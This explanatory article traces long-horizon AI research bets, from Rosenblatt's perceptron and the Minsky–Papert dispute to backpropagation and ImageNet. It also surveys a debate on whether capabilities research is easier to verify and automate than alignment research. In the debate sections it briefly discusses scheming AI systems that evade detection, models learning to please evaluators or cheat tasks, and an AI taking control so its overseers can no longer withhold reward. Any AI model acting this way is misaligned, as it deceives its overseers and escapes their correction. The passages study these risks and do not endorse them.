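# Long-Horizon Research Bets in AI Capabilities and How They Were Settled

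## What a long-horizon research bet is and how AI research is checked

A research bet is a commitment of years of work or funding to a research direction before evidence can show whether it will succeed. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made many such bets, and some remained unsettled for decades. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed a network of simple adjustable units for interpreting images. Most of the field accepted networks as the way to interpret images only after a much larger one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Other bets failed, and some are still unsettled.

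### Symbolic AI and neural networks

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols, rules and logical statements. To make a symbolic program recognise a handwritten 7, a programmer works out what distinguishes a 7 from a 1 and writes it down as rules for the program to apply. Connectionism instead trains a network of simple units on examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a symbolic system stores information in strings of symbols, whereas a network stores it in the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths are numbers, so a trained network contains no written rule for recognising a 7.

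Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the sum is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the output is f(z). A common f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, each feeding the next. The input layer might receive the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the output layer might give one score for each digit from 0 to 9. Researchers call the units between these two layers hidden units. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) liken the weights to knobs. A typical system at the time could have hundreds of millions of them.

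Training sets the model's weights. They start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. The training program takes an example with a known answer, measures the error in the model's output, and calculates how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, a figure called the gradient. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

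A single unit that multiplies its input of 2 by its weight of 0.5 outputs 1. If the target is 3 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is ½(1 − 3)² = 2. The gradient with respect to the weight is the difference times the input, (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so raising the weight lowers the error. Subtracting 0.01 times the gradient raises the weight to 0.54, which brings the output to 1.08 and the error down to about 1.84. Training repeats this over many examples.

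The calculation is harder in a network with many layers, because a weight near the input affects the output only through the layers after it. The backpropagation algorithm computes how each weight should change to reduce error. It starts at the output, where the program can compare the result directly with the target, and works backwards. To find the gradient for a hidden unit's output, it takes the gradient at each unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies it by the connecting weight, and adds up the results. One backward pass therefore gives a gradient for every weight in the network. LeCun and colleagues describe the procedure as a practical application of the chain rule of calculus. After training, the developer runs the network on a test set of examples not used in training, because a network can do well on its training examples without having learnt anything that applies to new ones.

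Labelled answers are expensive, and some kinds of training don't need them. Pretraining means training a model on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. With text, the model usually learns to predict the next word, which requires no human labels. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, using numerical rewards for good outcomes instead of correct answers to copy.

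### Benchmarks, compute and data

A benchmark lets researchers compete on a shared test set. Its makers publish a dataset, split it into training and test examples, and fix a scoring method. Competitors may use the training examples however they like, and their models are ranked by their scores on the test examples. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits introduced in 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its usual form. The computer scientist Yann LeCun kept an MNIST leaderboard on his website. In the February 1999 version, which the textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces, the simplest method got 12 per cent of the test digits wrong and the best got 0.7 per cent wrong.

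Benchmarks spread in the late 1980s after an AI winter, a period when funding for and interest in AI, or one approach to it, fall sharply. Funding agencies had grown wary of a field that promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, responded by introducing shared speech datasets and judging his programme by the scores on them. Kenneth Church recalled, in a passage quoted in *Datasets*, that researchers who had objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA's framework replaced grand claims about general intelligence with concrete learning problems, which helped move the field from symbolic AI towards machine learning. This way of checking research arguably favoured machine learning from the start, because its progress could be measured as a falling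 error rate.

Critics have long complained that builders tune their models to the quirks of a test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts this, but points out that models keep their ranking from one dataset to another even when their accuracies change. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy dataset built to differ from ImageNet in everything except size, and the designs ranked in the same order. Language models have made rankings less dependable because they train on much of the internet, which may already include material close to the test questions.

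Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations. With more compute and data, researchers can train a larger network on more examples. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, with a network that LeCun described in 1998. The designs were similar, but LeCun's network had 60,000 trainable weights and AlexNet had 60 million. Nobody could have trained AlexNet in the early 1990s, because no chip was fast enough and collecting the images would have been hugely expensive.

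The price of a given result also falls. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, about the company's language model GPT-2. Training it in 2019 took seven days and about $43,000. By January 2026, better software and newer chips let Karpathy beat its score on the same set of tests in three hours for about $73. An experiment that is impractical for one generation of researchers may therefore take the next only an afternoon. Researchers can also forecast some of the benefit of scale with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute.

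### Checking an experiment and checking a direction

A single experiment can produce a result within hours, sometimes minutes. In March 2026 Karpathy set an AI agent to improve the training code of a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, and keeps or discards the change (Karpathy, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. About 97 per cent of the attempts produced no improvement, but each took only five minutes of training. Such failures are common in machine learning. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), a large share of time and compute goes into experiments that researchers later discard.

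Such an experiment establishes only a narrow result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 successive records. Each record is a clear win by the contest's own rules, but METR warns that gains on a model of 124 million weights may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. Some gains do hold. Muon, a method of adjusting weights that came out of the contest, was used to train the large Chinese model Kimi K2. The only sure way to find out whether a gain holds is to repeat the experiment at the larger size, which costs more.

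A whole research direction is harder to judge, because the bet is on what a method will do after years of development, often with computers and data that do not exist yet. A poor result today may therefore be weak evidence against the method. Neural networks are an example. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden units on tasks that networks without them cannot do. By the mid-1990s American banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques, but the method still failed on larger and more complex images.

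Experiments in the 1990s gave quick, accurate results but did not settle which method would prove better in the long run. On the MNIST leaderboard of 1999, one of LeCun's neural networks and a support vector machine, a rival method with a more elegant mathematical theory, both had an error rate of 0.8 per cent. The best entry, a combination of networks, was better by 0.1 percentage points, or ten test images. Many researchers switched to support vector machines. LeCun and colleagues recall a common belief that training a neural network would get stuck at poor settings of its weights. This is rarely a problem in practice for large networks, but in the 1990s nobody had the computing power to train one as large as the network that settled the question in 2012.

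### Resolution, decisive tests and taste

A bet is resolved when informed supporters and opponents agree that it has succeeded or failed. The fastest way to resolve one is a decisive test, which is a result whose meaning both sides accept and which someone can obtain at acceptable cost and risk. Acceptance depends on the audience as much as on the result. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, carried a stigma, and that only striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood began to change minds. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats the 2012 result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift and 2013 as its first year, so in this case the test and the resolution came close together, though they don't always. A field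 can also come to agree gradually as funders leave and students choose other topics, but that kind of agreement is weaker evidence about the merits of the research direction.

A bet can look lost to the people who made it just before it is settled. Fei-Fei Li's team spent more than two years building the ImageNet dataset against the advice of colleagues. The first two rounds of the ImageNet contest, in 2010 and 2011, brought only small gains from familiar methods. In her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, Li recalls beginning to suspect after these results that her gamble on ImageNet had failed, but AlexNet won the next round.

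Researchers have to rely on research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and methods before results are in. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of this ability in AI systems, uses a wider definition that includes designing and interpreting experiments. The test itself is narrower, because it fixes the problem, gives each attempt 40 hours on one graphics processor, and deliberately uses tasks with quick feedback. Someone who is good at choosing next week's experiment may still be poor at choosing a direction for the next decade. Taste in directions is much harder to measure. According to *IdeaTaste* (2026), any test of taste needs a reference for which choices are worth making, and for a direction that reference may not exist until the bet resolves.

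### Four outcomes

The simplest outcome is vindication, where the research direction works as its backers claimed, for roughly the reasons they gave. Neural networks for image recognition are an example.

A research direction is refuted when both sides agree that it will not deliver. Programs that recognise images by logical rules are close to an example. According to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), researchers pursued them until the 1980s, when the computing resources they required became prohibitive. The example is awkward because a shortage of computing power also held back neural networks in the 1990s, and that counts as bad luck rather than refutation. To refute a direction properly, a critic has to show that it would fail even with more compute.

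A bet may also prove right for a different reason from the one its backers gave. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced a way of pretraining deep networks one layer at a time, without labels, and interest in such networks revived. LeCun and colleagues report that once deep learning had recovered its standing, pretraining turned out to be necessary only for small data sets. Anyone who had backed deep networks because of layer-by-layer pretraining was right about the networks but largely wrong about what they needed, and deserves less credit for their judgment than someone who was right about both.

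The remaining bets are undecided because informed people still disagree or nobody has been able to run the test. An undecided idea may be premature, meaning that it is sound but nobody can yet show that it works because compute, data or a companion method is missing. It may also be mistaken, and the two cases can look much the same until the missing piece is available. Some disputes may never be resolved because the positions merge. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neural networks with built-in symbolic parts, which make it harder to say which side of the old argument between neural and symbolic approaches a given model supports.

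### Why the question matters now

AI systems are taking over parts of AI research. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that agents write much of the code at the leading laboratories and support a growing number of experiments. However, a risk assessment inside four of those laboratories found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas. If AI systems come to do most of the research, work that people or programs can check may advance faster than work they can't. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* raises the possibility that capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, will be much easier to automate than safety research, partly because nobody can safely try out a safety technique on a superintelligent system. Much of safety research is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *Automated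 Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that alignment research involves many tasks without clear criteria for success. This comparison assumes that capabilities research can be checked. That is true of a five-minute training run, but researchers disagree about whether it is true of choosing a research direction.

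## Three views on whether capabilities research rests on judgment that cannot be checked

On the symmetry view, capabilities researchers, like alignment researchers, chose their directions by taste that nobody could verify at the time, so alignment research is not a special case. On the eventual-test view, benchmark scores, products or company revenue eventually show whether a capabilities idea works, and researchers whose attempt fails can try again, whereas alignment research may have no such test. On the mixed view, some work in each field is easy to check and some is not, so comparing the fields as wholes is a mistake.

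Most of the argument has been about automating research rather than about its history. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether AI systems could safely take over that research. The answer depends partly on whether developers can tell good work from bad. If they can, Carlsmith points out, they can train a system directly on that signal, or at least keep adjusting the system until its work improves. Participants in the debate use capabilities research as a comparison, usually with little detail about particular cases.

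### The symmetry view

Few people state the symmetry view outright. Parts of it appear in forum debates and in concessions by people who think alignment research is harder to check.

One online debate was about handing safety research to AI systems that are not scheming, meaning not secretly working against their developers. One participant asked why capabilities research would then get better feedback than safety research. When pressed, the participant agreed that it does today, because capabilities researchers can experiment on existing systems while alignment researchers mostly have to wait for the future systems that worry them. But the participant expected the gap to narrow once AI systems are good enough to do the research, since alignment researchers could then study those systems. The opponent replied that scheming systems are hard to study, even with capable AI assistants, because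 they try to avoid detection. The first participant accepted this for research on scheming itself, but not for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, which can make progress on models that do not scheme.

On taste, some of the best support for the symmetry view comes from people who do not hold it. Carlsmith argues that capabilities researchers interpret data, form hypotheses and decide which experiments to run first, rather than blindly trying changes until a number goes up. He imagines a developer who asks an AI system for an overall plan to build artificial general intelligence and gets one that plays to the developer's own mistaken ideas about AI and fails. Charlie Griffin, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly concedes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues, that it is hard to tell whether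 a research idea is good by looking at the idea alone.

Another forum commenter objects that nobody knows whether capabilities are the easier technical problem. The commenter says eminent scientists would have misjudged the difficulty of flight or nuclear energy a few years before each arrived.

For example, a researcher choosing between neural networks and support vector machines in 1999 could not have used MNIST results to decide, because the two performed equally well on it. The ImageNet result that favored neural networks did not come until 2012.

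Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work by its contents from judging it by the process that produced it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can study its claims, or can consider its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Someone who funds a research direction decades early has few results to inspect and must rely heavily on their judgment of the researchers, and alignment funders are in much the same position today.

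The argument is weakest where it moves from researchers' choices to the field's progress. Researchers can choose badly most of the time and the field can still advance, provided that they make many different bets and later results separate the good ones from the bad. In that case capabilities research needed those results but not reliable taste. The symmetry view helps alignment research only if researchers' judgment was already helping to identify good bets before the results came in.

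### The eventual-test view

Griffin starts from tasks where someone can safely try something, see what happens and adjust. The most informative test is often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. A petri dish experiment is safe, but its results may not match what the drug does in a person.

Three ways of training an AI system to be economically productive illustrate this trade-off for capabilities. A developer could reward the system for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, of a real trading wallet, or of a whole company by any legal means. The virtual wallet puts no money at risk but is the least direct measure of economic success. The real wallet can lose money, and the company carries larger financial and legal risks. Griffin suggests that the risk may rise smoothly across the three, and that an irresponsible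 developer could in practice get some feedback and carry on even when using a whole company.

Work that is hard to judge directly can be judged by its consequences. It is difficult to say whether a document on company culture is well written, but its effects may appear in the firm's profits. Similarly, a capabilities research idea eventually either improves benchmark scores or doesn't. In alignment, nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the weights. Safe substitutes for that test are also suspect, because a system trained to produce research that human evaluators like may learn only to please them. Griffin says only that the feedback in capabilities research is not itself the dangerous part, and does not claim that automating the research is safe.

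A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that revenue from AI can ultimately measure capabilities, as can global chip and electricity production later on, whereas people can evaluate alignment only through fallible human judgment. The commenter added that capabilities researchers can try again after a failure, and concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible.

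Another commenter on the essay questioned whether good evaluation is as widely needed as Carlsmith supposed. The commenter argued that people notice when code written to cheat its tests does not work, and that a bad head of marketing brings in no customers. The commenter imagined giving an AI system $100,000 and promising it a reward if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before giving the reward, to check for lawbreaking or other tricks, and would never need to judge the system's business decisions. The method fails for alignment because the most important failure is the AI system taking control, after which the owner can no longer withhold the reward.

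Carlsmith had already noted that such rewards take a long time to arrive, so there are few to learn from. The commenter answered that people reached the moon without having practised on earlier moon landings. That may resolve the worry about training an AI system, but it doesn't help a funder who has to decide now which of two projects to support.

The chance to try again is arguably more important than the precision of the test. Carlsmith observes that when a flaw in capabilities research ruins a training run, the developer starts over. After a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe, there might be no one able to start over. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, warns against concluding that experiments on present systems are therefore useless for alignment. Someone can consistently think these experiments are incredibly valuable and that researchers will not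 get enough of them by default. Wei Dai, who writes on AI risk, worries that AI systems that do try to solve alignment but are not good enough might produce solutions that look good to people and to themselves.

The eventual-test view also has a timing problem, because the test can come after a researcher's career has ended, too late to help them choose what to work on. A trading wallet can be judged in days and a company in years, but neural networks took more than half a century to be generally accepted for image recognition. Griffin accepts that rewards in capabilities research may be sparse, but thinks this problem affects both fields about equally.

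According to the same note, the size of the difference between the fields depends on two further disagreements, about how much of what researchers have learned from experiments on current models will still hold for superhuman ones, and about whether AI systems improve continuously or in jumps. A reader replied that progress had been fast but very continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. If that continues, researchers can use each model as a fairly close test of the methods they will use on the next. A second reader was less comfortable with how the people in charge would check the result, since governments and company heads might have to trust experts, much as US Army officers took the physicists' word that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

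### The mixed view

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they mainly check whether a precise measurement improved. His standard example is a model's error in predicting internet text. Capabilities research includes a lot of this work, but alignment researchers can also measure how often a model flatters its user or cheats on a task, and try to reduce the rate.

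In "normal science" there is often no single number to judge results by. Researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next. People have a fairly good record of judging such work, and Carlsmith attributes this to repeated contact with experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Judging work is harder in fields where these are weaker. Economists, for example, often cannot run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists have trouble settling disputes that yield no testable prediction. Carlsmith counts parts of capabilities research as normal science, along with much of alignment research, such as experiments showing that a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned more generally. These alignment experiments often need less compute than capabilities experiments.

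"Conceptual research" is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are the main examples, and disagreements in both tend to last. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include attempts to define agency precisely, early proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and overall strategies. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* uses the related term "fuzzy tasks" and adds that human judgment of them is systematically flawed.

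Whether a claim counts as conceptual depends on when it is judged. A forecast about the distant future has a true answer, but nobody can check that answer when deciding whether to believe the forecast. Some alignment ideas were conceptual when researchers proposed them and became testable as models improved. By the same standard, the choice to spend a career on neural networks in the early 1990s looks like a conceptual judgment that later became normal science. Carlsmith does not draw this conclusion and says little about how capabilities researchers choose long-term directions. If the conclusion is right, the mixed view is closer to the symmetry view than his essay suggests.

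One commenter objected that normal science already depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both measurements would only confirm both figures, so finding the error required asking what each experiment really measured. The commenter thought the shorter figure measured how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells, and that the researchers had wrongly assumed it left mainly by reabsorption.

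Carlsmith answered that his categories concern how people check an idea, not the kind of thinking that produces it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but other physicists could test it with mathematics and observation, so it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Similarly, someone who suspects that an assumption about nerve cells is wrong can propose a further experiment.

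The commenter then considered a harder case, in which an AI system judges whether a paper lacks a key idea. A person can usually check an idea the system supplies, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought capabilities researchers would face much the same difficulty when asking an AI for a new network design that trains more efficiently, and the commenter roughly agreed. Benchmarks have this limitation too, because they rank only the methods that people have entered.

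A different commenter thought the three categories were a distraction and preferred a single scale from easy to hard to verify. The commenter argued that some scientists work out the truth early from hints and indirect evidence, then gather more and more direct evidence until the rest give in, as happened with plate tectonics. In the commenter's view, philosophers have no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can gain senior posts and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith was happy with the single scale but wanted to keep the explanation of why some work is harder to verify. The commenter's account also allows for both taste, which lets some people see the answer early, and tests, which persuade everyone else.

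The division inside alignment affects what people choose to work on. A commenter under *a rocket interpretability analogy* thinks interpretability is popular because it offers manageable projects and quick feedback, which most directions that could help align much more capable systems do not. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, finds a similar division in the work he reviewed. AI systems were already taking over well-specified tasks, such as running a standard test on a new model. It was harder to turn a vague concern, such as a model deceiving its developers, into a question precise enough to test. Three of the five research programmes he considered had not found the right questions.

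How much this matters for safety depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs. Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will require a lot of it. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without needing major advances that nobody can test. Experiments could also improve the methods of checking. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them.

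### Where the views part

The history of particular bets can help settle several of these disagreements, including whether early evidence could distinguish good bets from bad ones. The symmetry view depends on cases where informed people looked at the same results and reasonably disagreed. If small experiments pointed clearly to the winner years in advance, capabilities researchers had a check that the symmetry view does not account for. What people wrote at the time is better evidence than what they remember. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that many experts later overstated the probability they had given the actual outcome. The commenter proposes that opponents agree on an experiment in advance and bet publicly on the result.

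The eventual-test view is strongest if bad directions also fail clearly enough for their supporters to accept it. A winning entry in a contest is easy to recognise, but backers of a losing method can often say that it needed more data, a faster computer or another few years, and sometimes they are right. If most failed directions faded away without a clear result, then capabilities research has had much better tests for success than for error.

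Proponents of each view must also explain why some ideas took so long to succeed. An idea may have been delayed because no computer could run it at the necessary size. In that case, the doubters were right that it would not work in their decade, and better judgment would have gained little. In the strongest version of this argument, the supply of compute largely determines when an idea succeeds. Alternatively, researchers may have misread evidence they already had, or missed a method they could have found sooner. If so, better judgment could have saved the field years.

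Taste may be little more than luck. When many researchers back different directions, some will be right by chance, and people will later credit them with foresight. Repeated success would be better evidence of skill, especially if the researcher gave the correct reasons in advance. Africa speculates that taste may come down to reasoning and search, in which case an AI system could learn to find what look like intuitive leaps. Carlsmith describes a possible way to test judgment about the future, which is to train a model only on data from before some date and ask it to predict what came next. Research directions would suit this test, though few cases have been settled.

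The last disagreement is whether alignment bets get comparable tests. It would remain even if the symmetry view were entirely right about how people chose capabilities directions. Supporters of neural networks could be wrong about the timing for 20 years and still enter a contest in 2012. Alignment researchers can run many tests on present models, but a method meant for superintelligent systems may not face its first full test until it is too late to recover from failure.

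## Neural networks from the perceptron to the 2012 ImageNet result

The argument over neural networks lasted more than fifty years. For much of that time, both sides agreed on what existing networks could do but disagreed about what larger ones would do. Rosenblatt's perceptron was the first network they argued about.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If the output was 1 and should have been 0, it subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1. In both cases, the weight wᵢ on input xᵢ becomes wᵢ + (t − y)xᵢ, where t is the target and y is the output. Rosenblatt showed that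 if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

Frank Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had a 20 × 20 grid of light sensors. Fixed connections linked the sensors to 512 intermediate units, and adjustable connections linked those units to 8 output units. Researchers now call it a single-layer machine because training changed only the adjustable connections.

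The rule cannot solve some tasks because no correct setting exists. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For each case, the table shows the condition a single unit must meet, then the sum that reaches the output unit when one hidden unit is added.

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Correct output | Condition on a single unit | Sum at the output unit with a hidden unit |
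|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, the sum is greater than θ, which contradicts the condition in the bottom row. So no single unit can meet all four conditions, however long it trains. The hidden unit solves the problem by firing only when both inputs are 1, using two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. When it fires, it sends −2 to the output unit, which also receives both inputs directly and has a threshold of 0.5.

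Researchers understood the limits of single-layer networks years before those limits became famous. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), based partly on interviews with the people involved, cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to illustrate these limits. Hawkins knew that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but they were hard to train because a trainer can tell an output unit what its answer should have been but has no correct answer to give a hidden unit.

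Some of Rosenblatt's publicity was extravagant, as his opponents complained, but in his 1962 book he listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers. He explained that his machine treated two squares as similar only if they covered much the same part of the grid, so it could not recognise a square that had moved to the other side. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising relations such as one shape being inside another.

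### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in symbolic AI, had gone to school with Rosenblatt and argued with him at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In about 1963, he and the mathematician Seymour Papert began a detailed study of what perceptrons could not do. Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the work, and said they had believed that research on neural networks was wasting funds and effort. They published the study in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

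Minsky and Papert's proofs concern single-layer machines in which each intermediate unit receives signals from only a small part of the image. They thought the design was interesting only under this restriction, because its appeal lay in combining many simple local measurements. They proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, a task called parity, unless at least one unit receives signals from the entire image. XOR is parity with two points. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece (connectedness), some unit must cover a number of points that grows with the size of the image, reaching many hundreds on a 100 × 100 grid.

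One version of the connectedness proof needs only a little arithmetic. Take a long figure in two pieces, whose left and right ends are too far apart for any one unit to cover both. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. Suppose the output unit outputs "connected" when its total is above zero, and let S be the total for the original figure. That figure is disconnected, so S must be zero or less. The left-hand change adds a to the total and the right-hand change adds b. Each change alone connects the figure, so S + a and S + b must both be above zero, which means a and b are both positive. Because no unit covers both ends, making both changes gives a total of S + a + b. This is also above zero, so the machine wrongly outputs "connected" for a figure in two pieces.

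Minsky and Papert pointed out that a short program on an ordinary computer could solve both problems. They proved nothing about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to the book in 1970. He argued that it was strange to expect a model of human perception to tell whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, since people cannot do this at a glance. He also complained that the book treated the single-layer machine as the final structure, when its builders had meant it as a temporary step. The complaint was fair, but Block had no training method for larger networks either, and could only suggest that they might behave in interesting ways once the mathematics existed. In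 1970, informed people on both sides were relying on intuition about the most important question, which was what larger networks could do.

### How the first controversy closed

*Perceptrons* is popularly said to have ended neural network research. The Open University, for example, tells students that the book often gets the credit for ending the generous funding of perceptron research. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that the standard history gave him a part in a romantic story that sounded like a fairy tale. He also said that AI researchers had wrongly taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. Olazaran notes that neural networks were popular again by then, which gave Papert a reason to distance himself from the old reading. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had told a journalist that several thousand papers had appeared on perceptrons and that the book put a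 stop to them.

Two of the three main American neural network groups had left the field by about 1966, three years before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, so the dates do not support the popular account that the book drove researchers away. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years looking for a way to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the learning rule they had devised for single units was working very well in adaptive antennas, and it later proved useful for cancelling echoes on telephone lines. Frustrated by multilayer networks, Widrow chose the antenna work, which he could prove correct.

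At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group ran out of money for its network machine at about the same time. Rosen and his colleague Nils Nilsson both recalled that training a second layer was an unsolved problem. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbolic programs.

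Rosenblatt kept working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but he could not get the money he wanted. His main backer, the US Office of Naval Research, gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000. The defence research agency ARPA, later DARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office was certain that, well before the book came out, Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

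Olazaran argues that the technical merits cannot explain the outcome, because the two sides disputed those merits. He says the opponents won because they had stronger support, including from ARPA, the digital computer and the early successes of symbolic AI. His interviews also support a simpler explanation. Several able groups had worked on the same problem for years without solving it, and funders could reasonably have noticed. In *the perceptron controversy*, Yuxi Liu likewise attributes the decline to technical limits on making networks larger. Because nobody could yet train a multilayer network, much of the field concluded that nobody should try, which neither explanation justifies.

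Denicoff described the problem from a funder's side. He had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars. Some may have been right, but he had no way to tell which.

### Backpropagation and the revival

Rosenblatt had come close to the missing method. His 1962 book describes a procedure for sending errors back from the output units towards the sensors, though he had no theory of how well it would work. Part of the obstacle was the threshold, which makes a unit jump from 0 to 1. A tiny change in the unit's weights usually leaves its output the same, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting them. With a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the jump, every small change has some effect, and the chain rule can trace it back through the layers. Widrow later wrote that early researchers used hard thresholds almost exclusively,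 and that the idea never occurred to them. Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the best-known networks of the 1980s, told Olazaran that the change looked very small but was mathematically "like night to day".

Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, had an equivalent method by the early 1970s. He recalled showing it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and finding him uninterested. Minsky also remembered the idea, which he had thought impractical because it learned slowly, would probably get stuck at poor settings, and was perhaps too demanding for the slow, expensive computers of 1970. Werbos's examiners did not think that training a multilayer perceptron was enough for a doctorate, so he applied the method to political forecasting instead. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project but failed to get support for it.

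By the mid-1980s David Parker in the United States, LeCun in France, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had apparently found backpropagation independently. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos at the time. These separate discoveries suggest that the idea had been within reach, and that some of the lost years were due to poor judgment rather than slow computers.

The 1986 results did not convince Minsky and Papert. Rumelhart and his colleagues had trained a small network to compute parity for four inputs, which took 2,825 passes through the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 presentations. They reported that poor settings were rarely a problem in practice, and that they had answered the challenge in *Perceptrons*. In the book's 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert asked whether 45,200 presentations for such a small task was good or bad. They argued that methods which improve a network by small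 steps always work on easy problems but tend to become impractical on large ones, and that nobody had shown backpropagation to be an exception. Cheaper computing had also changed the standard for success. Minsky told Olazaran that an efficient method in the 1960s meant one that needed a few thousand trials, whereas a million was no longer so bad.

NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986, was a more impressive demonstration. It learned to pronounce English text by looking at seven letters at a time and choosing the sound for the middle one. After 50,000 training steps, or about 12 hours on a VAX minicomputer, it was 95 per cent accurate on its training words and 78 per cent accurate on a new passage from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial system based on written rules, performed better. Supporters of NETtalk pointed out that DECtalk had taken about 15 years of research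 and NETtalk a single summer. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, answered that the comparable part of his system had taken only three years. Computers like the VAX had been on sale since the late 1970s, so a demonstration on this scale could probably have come several years earlier if someone with a laboratory had taken up Werbos's method.

Researchers returned to neural networks in large numbers. A neural network meeting in California in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in San Diego in 1987 had 1,500. In 1988 DARPA announced a programme to fund research in the field. Olazaran, finishing his thesis in 1991, thought it was clear that this time the dispute would not end with either side being rejected.

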